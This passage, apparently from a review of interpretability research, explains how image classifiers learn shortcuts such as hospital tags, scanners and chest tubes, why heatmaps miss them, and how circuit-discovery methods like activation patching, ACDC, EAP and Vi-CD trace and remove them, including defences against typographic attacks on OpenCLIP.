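Here $x$ is a negative X-ray, $y$ is a positive one, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. Without this term, $G$ could replace every patient with a different one.

The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, so the changes included features they relied on. But the generators learned from the data without access to the classifiers, and they changed several features at once, so a reversed diagnosis doesn't show whether the cloudier lungs or the new marker caused it.

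DeGrave and colleagues exposed shortcuts by editing one cue at a time. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the model's log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that only four of these swaps raised the negative image's log odds by more than the marker did, and that none lowered the positive image's by as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive X-rays, raised its log odds by 6.57.

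These figures confirm that the networks could rely on markers and on the patient's position, but they come from individual examples, so they don't give the average effect of a marker. Reliance on the diaphragm is only suspected, because the edits did not test it separately.

External testing can also miss shortcuts that work at both the original and the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals. If more men than women test positive at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut without performing worse in the external test. The patient's position carried over between the two datasets in the same way. So some of the performance that survived in Spain may also have come from shortcuts.

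### Hip fractures without a heatmap

Some shortcuts have no clear outline, so they can't be cut out of the image. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They tried to predict fractures and 19 other facts from the image alone. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.98 for its manufacturer, but only 0.78 for fractures. Because hospitals send different patients to different machines, a fracture model could make much better predictions by recognising the scanner.

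To test this, Badgeley and colleagues changed which X-rays they used without altering the images. They paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with the fracture-free X-ray whose recorded details were most similar. For example, if a patient of 80 had a fracture and a recent fall, her X-ray would ideally be paired with one taken on the same machine, of a patient of about 80 who had also fallen recently but had no fracture. In a set of such pairs, the scanner and the patient's age no longer help to predict a fracture, but a model that detects fractures should do about as well as before.

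| Test set | X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All held-back X-rays | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Partners chosen at random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Partners matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Also matched on weight for height, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department, urgency and other hospital details | 411 | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex, the more usual precaution, would have almost entirely missed the problem.

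The model's design probably made it rely more on the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to ten numbers that captured most of the variation between X-rays, and trained only a simple final step on those. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. They had also shrunk the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, which can blur a fine fracture line but preserves the overall look a scanner gives its images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to learn a shortcut when the proper features are noisier than the spurious ones. The result therefore doesn't mean that every fracture model relies on the scanner.

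Badgeley and colleagues also tested a model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched partners. This model first cropped the X-ray to the hip joint and then examined it at a much higher resolution, and its training data contained a larger share of fractures. The Australian records listed fewer details to match on, so this check could have missed a shortcut, but there is little sign of one with an AUC that high.

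Matching needs no access to the model beyond its answers, but it does need good records and enough patients to choose from, and it can't control for details nobody recorded. A heatmap would probably have been little help with the scanner, since Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of a chest X-ray were enough to identify the hospital.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate COVID-19 cases from the others, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the cases in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. These are properties of the whole image, like the blur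 that heatmaps failed to reveal in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents free software that runs broader checks of this kind and flags images for a person to review. Neither method tests whether a given model relies on what the method finds.

### A chest tube in 2026

Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a model might detect a collapsed lung by its treatment, a chest tube. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, show an apparent case. Their classifier cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately, and takes the average:

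$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i .$$

Since the patches can't exchange information, each patch's share of the final score is exact. With this restriction, the average AUC over ten kinds of finding was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type.

In one X-ray that the model wrongly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, the patches with the strongest evidence lay along a chest tube. Wienholt and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and a related method, Eigen-CAM, to the ordinary network, and all three highlighted the tube too.

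The patch classifier's arithmetic shows that those patches certainly raised the score. But each patch also contains some lung tissue, so ruling out everything except the tube would require an edit that removed only the tube. The evidence about the ordinary network is weaker, because its heatmaps don't guarantee that the highlighted regions raised the score. Still, four maps from two models highlight the same cue, which doctors had good reason to suspect.

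In *MedicalPatchNet*, a scanner's overall look would affect all patches alike, so the map would be fairly even and would not reveal the cause.

### How well do heatmaps find disease?

Many studies judge medical heatmaps by comparing them with outlines drawn by doctors. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022), the standard benchmark for chest X-rays, tested seven heatmap methods on ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM did best overall, but all seven located the findings less well than radiologists did. On average, Grad-CAM's highlighted areas overlapped the reference outlines 24 per cent less than outlines drawn by a second group of radiologists did. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

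Wienholt and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same X-rays with newer networks. The table gives the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest point lay inside the doctors' outline.

| Finding | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | MedicalPatchNet | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.246 | 0.269 | 0.972 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Lung lesion | 0.216 | 0.284 | 0.564 | 0.850 |
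| Tubes and other devices | 0.272 | 0.225 | 0.668 | 0.933 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.516 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.510 |
| Average of all ten findings | 0.376 | 0.325 | 0.485 | 0.814 |

The figures for a collapsed lung come from very few X-rays, and the 95 per cent interval for Grad-CAM runs from 0 to 0.5. Grad-CAM++ scored lower than Grad-CAM on average but did best on another measure, overlap with the outlines in correctly detected cases.

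Results for lung CT scans vary even more. *Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to four convolutional networks and one vision transformer, and the maps differed considerably between architectures. They highlighted the tumours well in most of the convolutional networks but were much less faithful for the transformer, which Panboonyuen attributes to how attention combines distant parts of the image.

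*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports far more favourable results for heatmaps. In 91 per cent of 912 CT images, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on the lesion. Three radiologists always judged the images first without the maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from seeing the same scan twice.

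### What a hit or a miss means

A low hit rate may mean that the model relied on something other than the disease, or that the heatmap failed to show what the model relied on. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't separate these explanations. For collapsed lungs, where Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.195, the heatmaps could be correctly highlighting chest tubes that the model relied on, or highlighting regions the model didn't use.

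The score can even favour the worse heatmap. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a fracture classifier that relies only on the side markers. A heatmap that accurately showed this would never hit the fracture, but a useless method that highlighted random pieces of bone sometimes would.

A heatmap that highlights the lesion is therefore weak evidence that the classifier isn't using a shortcut. The shortcut may also be in the same pixels as the lesion, or affect the score through the cells over the lesion.

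Heat away from the lesion may also have causes other than a shortcut. To diagnose an enlarged heart, a radiologist outlines the whole heart, but a network may need only the edges, which determine its width. Fluid congestion in the lungs often occurs with an enlarged heart, so heat on the heart can make medical sense when a network is diagnosing congestion. Some methods also highlight anything bright with sharp edges, as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks.

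Clinicians' judgements of heatmaps have the same weakness. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from images that *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier from 2026, had classified correctly. The heat at least partly matched the expected region in 95 of them and fell on an artefact in nine. Those nine are worth following up because the model classified the images correctly, so an accuracy test would not have singled them out. Erasing each artefact and running the model again would show which ones affected its output. The other 91 may still involve shortcuts that looked plausible to the clinicians.

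### From finding a shortcut to fixing it

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways to repair a classifier that has learned a shortcut. Three of the five build on explanation methods. The training data were scarce and the shortcuts very strong, as they might be in a small medical study.

| Method | Uses explanations | What it changes | Needs group labels |
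|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Yes | Adds counterfactual images to the training data | No |
| Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) | Yes | Trains the model to be less sensitive to the cue | Yes |
| Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) | Yes | Removes the cue's direction from the model's internal state | Yes |
| Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) | No | Trains for the group with the highest error | Yes |
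| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | No | Retrains the last layer on a small balanced set | Yes |

Group labels record each picture's class and whether it contains the cue. The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and CFKD improved the models most consistently. Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so another team should confirm this result.

Four of the five methods need to know which pictures contain the shortcut, and usually nobody has recorded that. Delzer and Bender therefore ran these methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels derived from SpRAy's groups. SpRAy had trouble when the cue was visually complex or when very few pictures broke the pattern. The horse and aeroplane cases were easier in this respect, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. SpRAy was the only detection tool in the comparison, so the study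 doesn't show whether another would have done better.

Scarce data also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a developer checks the model on 200 pictures, half from each class, and the shortcut gives the right label for 98 per cent of them. It gives the wrong label for only four pictures, two in each class. Accuracy on either pair can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so the result on a single picture can change which version of the model looks best. Delzer and Bender found that this problem made the choice of model and settings unreliable.

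Circuit analysis has to be judged against these simpler tools. Cutting out a tag or choosing matched patients requires no access to the network's internals, and SpRAy needs only one heatmap per picture. Generated counterfactuals require more training time. DeGrave and colleagues needed about a week to train each image-generating network, compared with five hours for a classifier. All of these methods can still miss a shortcut that is hard to edit, absent from the records and spread over the whole picture. They also don't show the cue's route through the network, which a circuit is meant to describe.

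## How is a circuit found and tested?

To trace a cue's route through a network, researchers describe the network as a graph, which is a set of components (the nodes) and the connections between them (the edges). In a transformer, the components are usually the attention heads and MLP blocks, which all add their outputs to the residual stream:

$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell .$$

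Here $r_\ell$ is the residual stream before layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. Because the stream is a sum, a component in layer 10 receives a separate contribution from every earlier component. The graph therefore has an edge from each component to every later one, not only to those in the next layer. A circuit is a subset of these edges.

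*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers begin with a narrow behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it, and a number that measures it. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The measure is the probability it gives to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gives to the rest. The researchers then choose how finely to divide the model, for example into whole attention heads or single neurons. These parts and the connections between them, called edges, form a graph. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. Finally, the researchers remove as much of the graph as they can without losing the behaviour.

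### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching, which needs two versions of an input. To study a classifier that relies on the hospital tag, the clean input could be an X-ray with the tag, and the corrupted input the same X-ray without it. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the clean input and record the class score.
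3. Run it on the clean input again, but replace the output of one component with the stored value. Let the rest of the computation continue as usual.
4. Subtract the new score from the score in step 2.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the effect of a set of components $S$ as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

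where $f$ is the model, $M$ is the measure of the behaviour, and $\tilde h_S$ stands for the stored values. Suppose the X-ray scores 7 with the tag and 3 without it. If patching one attention head lowers the score to 5, the effect is 2, which is half of the model's reliance on the tag.

Wang and Lu's swaps worked the same way, but replaced everything at the cue's positions in a layer. Patching single components shows which heads or channels carry the cue's influence.

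Some researchers replace the component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from a corrupted input, because zeros and averages can put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

### Telling P and Q apart

Activation patching distinguishes models P and Q, whose Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps were identical. The clean input is the picture with both the beak and the tint, and the corrupted input is the same picture without the tint. In the corrupted run, the tint channel outputs zero at all four positions.

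Putting these zeros into the clean run leaves P's score at 1, because P's weight on the tint channel is zero. Q's score falls from 1 to 0. The patch therefore has an effect of 0 on P and 1 on Q. Patching the beak channel with values from a picture without a beak has an effect of 1 on P and 0 on Q.

Editing the tint out of the picture gave the same figures for these models, so anyone who already suspects the tint doesn't need the patch. Patching could help more when nobody suspects the tint. Suppose the corrupted picture lacks the whole bird, and so lacks both the beak and the tint. Patching the channels one at a time still shows that P depends on one channel and Q on the other. The researcher then has to work out what Q's channel detects.

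### Removing connections one at a time

Patching a whole component measures its total effect. But a head that detects lettering may affect the class score through one later component and not through another. To separate these routes, researchers patch a single edge, which changes only what one component passes to another.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for important edges with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery):

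1. Start with the full graph and sort the components from the output back to the input.
2. At the first component in this order, replace the value on one incoming edge with the value from the corrupted run.
3. If the model's output hardly changes, remove the edge permanently, so that it carries the corrupted value from then on. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Test the component's other incoming edges in the same way, then move to the next component.

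ACDC measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is the graph that remains so far, ACDC removes edge $e$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

The threshold $\tau$ controls the size of the circuit. Suppose it is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.20 after earlier removals. The search removes an edge if doing so would raise the divergence to 0.22, since the increase is less than $\tau$, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.30.

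For the date task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had described.

However, ACDC's results depend on several choices. On two tiny transformers that run a known algorithm, it performed poorly with corrupted inputs but recovered the circuit perfectly when it used zeros instead. In one case, the order in which it tested the edges also changed the result. The method is slow too, because it runs the model separately for each edge.

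### Estimating every patch at once

A gradient can estimate the effect of a patch without running it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply this idea to every edge in the graph. If edge $e$ carries the value $a_e(x)$ on the clean input and $a_e(\tilde x)$ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect is

$$\hat s_e = \big(a_e(x) - a_e(\tilde x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e},$$

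with the gradient taken on the clean input. Their method, Edge Attribution Patching (EAP), keeps the edges with the largest estimates. It needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

Grad-CAM also multiplies activations by gradients. In a convolutional network, the estimate for channel $k$ is

$$\hat s_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\big(A^k_{ij}(x) - A^k_{ij}(\tilde x)\big).$$

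If the corrupted values are all zero, each term is a feature-map value times its own gradient. HiResCAM uses the same products, and Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients instead. The heatmap methods add the products over channels to get one number per position, while attribution patching adds them over positions to get one number per channel.

In the example of P and Q, the only nonzero product is 1/4 × 4 = 1, at the top left. It belongs to the beak channel in P and to the tint channel in Q. Adding over channels, as the heatmap does, gives both models a 1 at the top left, so their heatmaps are identical. Adding over positions instead gives 1 for the beak and 0 for the tint in P, and the reverse in Q, so the same gradients can distinguish the models.

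Because attribution patching uses gradients, it also has the plateau problem. Suppose a component outputs 2 with the hospital tag and 0 without it. The class score rises by 4 as the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The true effect of the patch is 4, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

The estimates can also be too large. Syed and colleagues compared estimates with real patches in a small model that completes documentation for computer code. The estimates were about twice as large as the real effects on average, and the two were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP also can't use the KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every gradient there is zero.

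Averaging the gradient over several points between the two values reduces the plateau problem. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use ten points, in the manner of Integrated Gradients:

$$\hat s_a = \big(a(x) - a(\tilde x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a(\tilde x) + \frac{n}{N}(a(x) - a(\tilde x))}.$$

In the example, the ten points are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The gradient is 4 at the five points below 1 and zero at the others, so the average is 2. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 4. A version of EAP called EAP-IG also averages gradients over several steps.

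Despite its errors, EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) shows that such a match is a poor test of whether a circuit works, so circuits need to be tested by running them. One EAP circuit contained at least 90 per cent of the components in a hand-found circuit, yet preserved none of the behaviour when researchers ran it alone. On another task, EAP probably failed because it missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block.

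### Sparse features instead of neurons

A circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks shows where information travels but not what the information is, because each component may do several jobs. Single neurons are smaller but often no easier to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so the properties have to share neurons.

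Suppose a hospital tag adds (1, 1) to the outputs of two neurons, and an immature bone adds (1, −1). The first neuron responds equally to both, so it would be wrong to call it a "tag detector" or a "bone detector". But the two properties are easy to separate along two other directions, half the sum of the outputs and half their difference. The tag adds 1 to half the sum and 0 to half the difference, while the bone adds 0 and 1.

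A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that searches for such directions. It rewrites the internal state $h$ as

$$h = \sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(h).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction, called a sparse feature, and $f_i(h)$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the part of the state that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training penalises this error. It also penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero on any one input. Marks and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as there are numbers in $h$.

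Marks and colleagues build a circuit by treating the features and the errors as components of the model and estimating the effect of patching each one. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the internal state, so leaving them out would change the model under study. Researchers can also build circuits from features using transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP block.

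Marks and colleagues tested their method on Pythia-70M, a small language model, by having it choose the verb form that matches subjects such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Averaged over four types of sentence, a feature circuit needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the behaviour, while a circuit of single neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. People rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons.

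Comparing circuits by number of nodes favours the features, because an error counts as one node but contains a list of numbers. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, they raised the threshold for one type of sentence, which left 86 nodes that accounted for only 21 per cent of the behaviour.

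### Faithfulness and completeness

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) notes that circuits often contain less than 5 per cent of a model's edges, so a test of faithfulness replaces most of the model. Marks and colleagues calculate faithfulness as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(\mathcal M)$ measures the full model's behaviour, $m(C)$ measures it with only circuit $C$ intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ measures it with every component replaced. If the class score is 7 for the full model, 6 for the circuit, and 3 with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is (6 − 3)/(7 − 3), or 0.75.

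Published scores aren't always comparable, because researchers use different formulas. Barez and colleagues define a sufficiency score that divides the circuit's result by the full model's without subtracting the baseline. In the same example, this gives 6/7, or 0.86, and even a circuit with no components would score 3/7, or 0.43. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, a 2024 paper, argues that researchers should test directly whether a circuit can perform the task, and reports that circuits from earlier patching methods often did badly on this test.

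Faithfulness can also exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 attention heads kept about 60 per cent of the behaviour, while a set of 189 did better than the intact model. This can happen when some of the replaced components were pushing the model away from the right answer. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

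A faithful circuit may still leave out part of the mechanism. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied a circuit in GPT-2 Small that identifies which of two people in a sentence received something. The full model favoured the right name by 3.56 points, and the circuit came within 0.46 points, or 13 per cent, of that. But when the researchers disabled the heads that normally supply the name, other heads took over. A test of faithfulness alone could miss these backup heads.

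The paper therefore adds a test of completeness. It removes the same components $K$ from both the circuit and the full model, and compares the results:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(\mathcal M \setminus K)\big| .$$

$F$ is the average score on the task, and the difference between the circuit's score and the full model's should be small whichever set $K$ of the circuit's components is removed from both. Suppose head A adds 4 to the score, and head B adds the same 4 only if A is missing. A circuit that contains only A scores 4, like the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. Without A, the circuit scores 0 and the full model still scores 4, which shows that the circuit is missing something. If B carried information about the hospital tag, the circuit could be fully faithful and still omit the shortcut.

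Testing every set $K$ quickly becomes impractical, since a circuit with 30 components has more than a billion such sets. Marks and colleagues use a single test instead. They remove the circuit, keep everything else, and compute the faithfulness of what remains, which should be close to 0. In the example with the two heads, it would be 1 because B alone can perform the task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists a further criterion, minimality, which requires every component in the circuit to be necessary.

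### Circuits in vision transformers

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to vision transformers and called the result Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery). They applied it to ViT-B, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and to OpenCLIP, which labels a picture by comparing it with written descriptions.

Corrupting a picture is harder than changing a word in a sentence, because an object covers many patches. Żukowska and colleagues used pairs of pictures from the ForAug dataset. One picture in each pair shows an object, such as a zebra. In the other, software has removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background, a process called inpainting. They used 128 pictures for each class, all of which the model had labelled correctly.

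They also simplified the graph by giving all the heads in a layer a shared input, which cuts the number of edges by roughly the number of heads per layer. The input to component $v$ is then

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $r_u(x)$ is the contribution of an earlier component $u$ on the clean picture and $r_u(\tilde x)$ is its contribution on the inpainted one. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't.

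Suppose one earlier component contributes 3 on the zebra picture and 1 on the inpainted one, while another contributes 2 on both. With both edges in the circuit, the input is 5. Removing the first edge lowers it to 3, but removing the second changes nothing. The same would happen with an edge that carried only information about the preserved background.

Vi-CD tests the edges in sequence, as ACDC does, but measures the change in the score of the correct class instead of the KL divergence. Vi-CD removes an edge if the change is below a threshold, which was 0.055 for the zebra circuit in ViT-B. Żukowska and colleagues chose the thresholds to make the circuits as small as possible while keeping more than 80 per cent of the model's performance.

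The finished circuits were judged by their accuracy on pictures of the class. On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached nearly full accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges. EAP-IG, the best of the faster methods, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. EAP did only slightly better than removing edges at random.

EAP's poor result and Syed and colleagues' finding that it did better than ACDC may both be right, because the studies used different models and tests. Syed and colleagues measured how well EAP recovered circuits that people had found by hand, while Żukowska and colleagues measured whether the circuits worked. Vi-CD did better but needs more computation, because it has to patch every edge at least once.

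Accuracy on one class is an incomplete test, because a circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would classify all the zebra pictures correctly. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and testing the result on pictures of both. They report that the merged circuits could distinguish the classes without further training. Circuits for similar classes, such as two breeds of corgi, also shared more edges than circuits for unrelated classes. This suggests that the circuits capture something about the class, although repeated searches for the same class found somewhat different edges.

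### Switching off a response to text

If a circuit is responsible for an unwanted behaviour, interfering with it should reduce that behaviour and leave others mostly intact. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks on OpenCLIP, in which the model might label a photograph of a dog "orange" because that word is written on it. Like the hospital tag, the written word changes the answer without changing the object.

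The circuit search used the picture with the text as the clean input and the same picture without the text as the corrupted one. The corrupted input is always the one that lacks the information under study, which here is the text. The search covered 13 words that worked well as attacks.

They then estimated the direction $v$ in which the text shifted the output of each component in the circuit. At each patch, they subtracted part of this direction from the component's output $h$:

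$$h' = h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\right)v .$$

The fraction measures how much of the text direction is present, and ReLU keeps the method from adding more of it. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction removes almost all of the text direction where it is present.

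The table shows the average results. An attack succeeds when the model's answer is the written word.

| Position of text | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy without text, before → after | Accuracy with text, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Text along the border (bezel) | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

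Żukowska and colleagues reported results at the correction strength that cut attack success by 90 per cent, so the large drops in the first column of results partly reflect that choice. The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is more useful to compare. It was only 1.2 percentage points when correcting for large text, but 7.2 when correcting for text along the border. With large text in the picture, the correction raised accuracy from 34.7 to 50.0 per cent, still below the 57.0 per cent that the unmodified model reached without text.

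Applying the correction to random edges reduced attack success much less, for a similar loss of accuracy. When Żukowska and colleagues used only edges outside the circuit, strong corrections up to the middle layers made the attacks more successful. These controls suggest that the effect comes from correcting the circuit's edges rather than from disturbing the network in general. Corrections to the early layers alone also worked, which fits Wang and Lu's finding that a cue is easier to remove before its influence has spread.

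A second test measures how often OpenCLIP wrongly matches harmless pictures to captions with danger-related words added. Corrections based on circuits for three kinds of gun lowered this rate from 11.68 per cent to between 4.86 and 5.69 per cent. As a control, the same test with random sets of edges of the same size lowered it to between 8.79 and 9.23 per cent. This is about 40 per cent of the reduction achieved with the circuits, so that share of the improvement can't be attributed to the circuits themselves.

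## What have circuits shown about shortcuts in image models?

The Vi-CD circuits that weakened typographic attacks on OpenCLIP came from a search for a known shortcut, written text. Circuit research can identify the property a model uses as a shortcut, trace how that property reaches the output, or remove its influence. A study can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. None of the main experiments below tested heatmaps on the same task, so any advantage over heatmaps has to be inferred.

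### The heads that carry written words

CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and OpenCLIP is a freely available family of them. These models probably give printed words so much weight because a word in a picture is often a good clue to the caption, but relying on that word is a shortcut when the task is to name the object.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of OpenCLIP that carry information about words written in an image. They wrote a wrong label at a random place on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained one probe to predict the object and another to predict the written word. The probes used only the class token, the extra position that gathers information for the output. The object became gradually easier to predict across the layers. The word was hard to predict in the first half of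 the network and much easier in the second, where accuracy ended above 99 per cent. Accuracy tended to rise after attention layers and fall after MLP blocks, so the researchers looked for attention heads that carry this information.

They scored each head by how much of its attention goes to text. For this they added text along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs, so they knew which patches $T$ contained it. If $a_t$ is the weight that the class token gives to patch $t$ in some head, the head's score for one picture is

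$$\frac{\sum_{t \in T} a_t}{\sum_{t} a_t}.$$

A head's score is the attention that the class token gives to the text, divided by the attention it gives to the whole picture. The attention it gives to itself is left out. A head that gives 0.2 to the class token, 0.6 to the text and 0.2 to the rest of the picture therefore scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. In ViT-B, the smallest of the five networks, a few heads scored at least two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The word in the picture became easy to predict only after these heads.

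The search then tries the heads in order of their scores, setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero and keeping the change if accuracy improves on pictures with misleading text. It stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. It selected 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L, with ViT-L having the largest share of any of the networks.

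Hufe and colleagues call such a set of heads a circuit, although it contains no edges. Their tests measure what happens without the heads, not whether the heads are enough on their own. In one experiment, they adjusted the heads' attention instead of switching the heads off. They fixed the share of attention that the class token gives to itself at $\alpha$ and divided the remaining $1-\alpha$ among the patches in the original proportions. Raising $\alpha$ made the attacks less effective and lowering it made them more effective, which is good evidence that these heads carry the word from the patches to the class token.

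The head with the highest score in ViT-B also responds to text that was already in a picture. Its total attention to the patches fell into two clusters on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures, and the pictures in the higher cluster contained watermarks, copyright tags and similar text. This text resembles the source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found on the horse photographs. A head like this could help someone search a dataset for classes in which such text is common.

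### Blurring the text works better

Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy on the pictures with added text by 17 to 22 percentage points, and changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures by less than one point. Hufe and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence, which uses a standard text detector to find the words and blurs them before the picture reaches the model.

| Network | Accuracy with misleading text | Heads switched off | Text blurred |
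|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Blurring did better in every network and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points. But the circuit search only has to run once, while the text detector has to run on every picture. For ViT-B, the search took about an hour on one graphics processor. The search also showed which heads carry the word, which blurring can't do.

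A word on a sticky note is a separate, visible object, and heatmaps have marked cues of this kind in controlled tests. Someone who notices the word in a heatmap can remove its influence by editing it out of the image, without knowing anything about attention heads.

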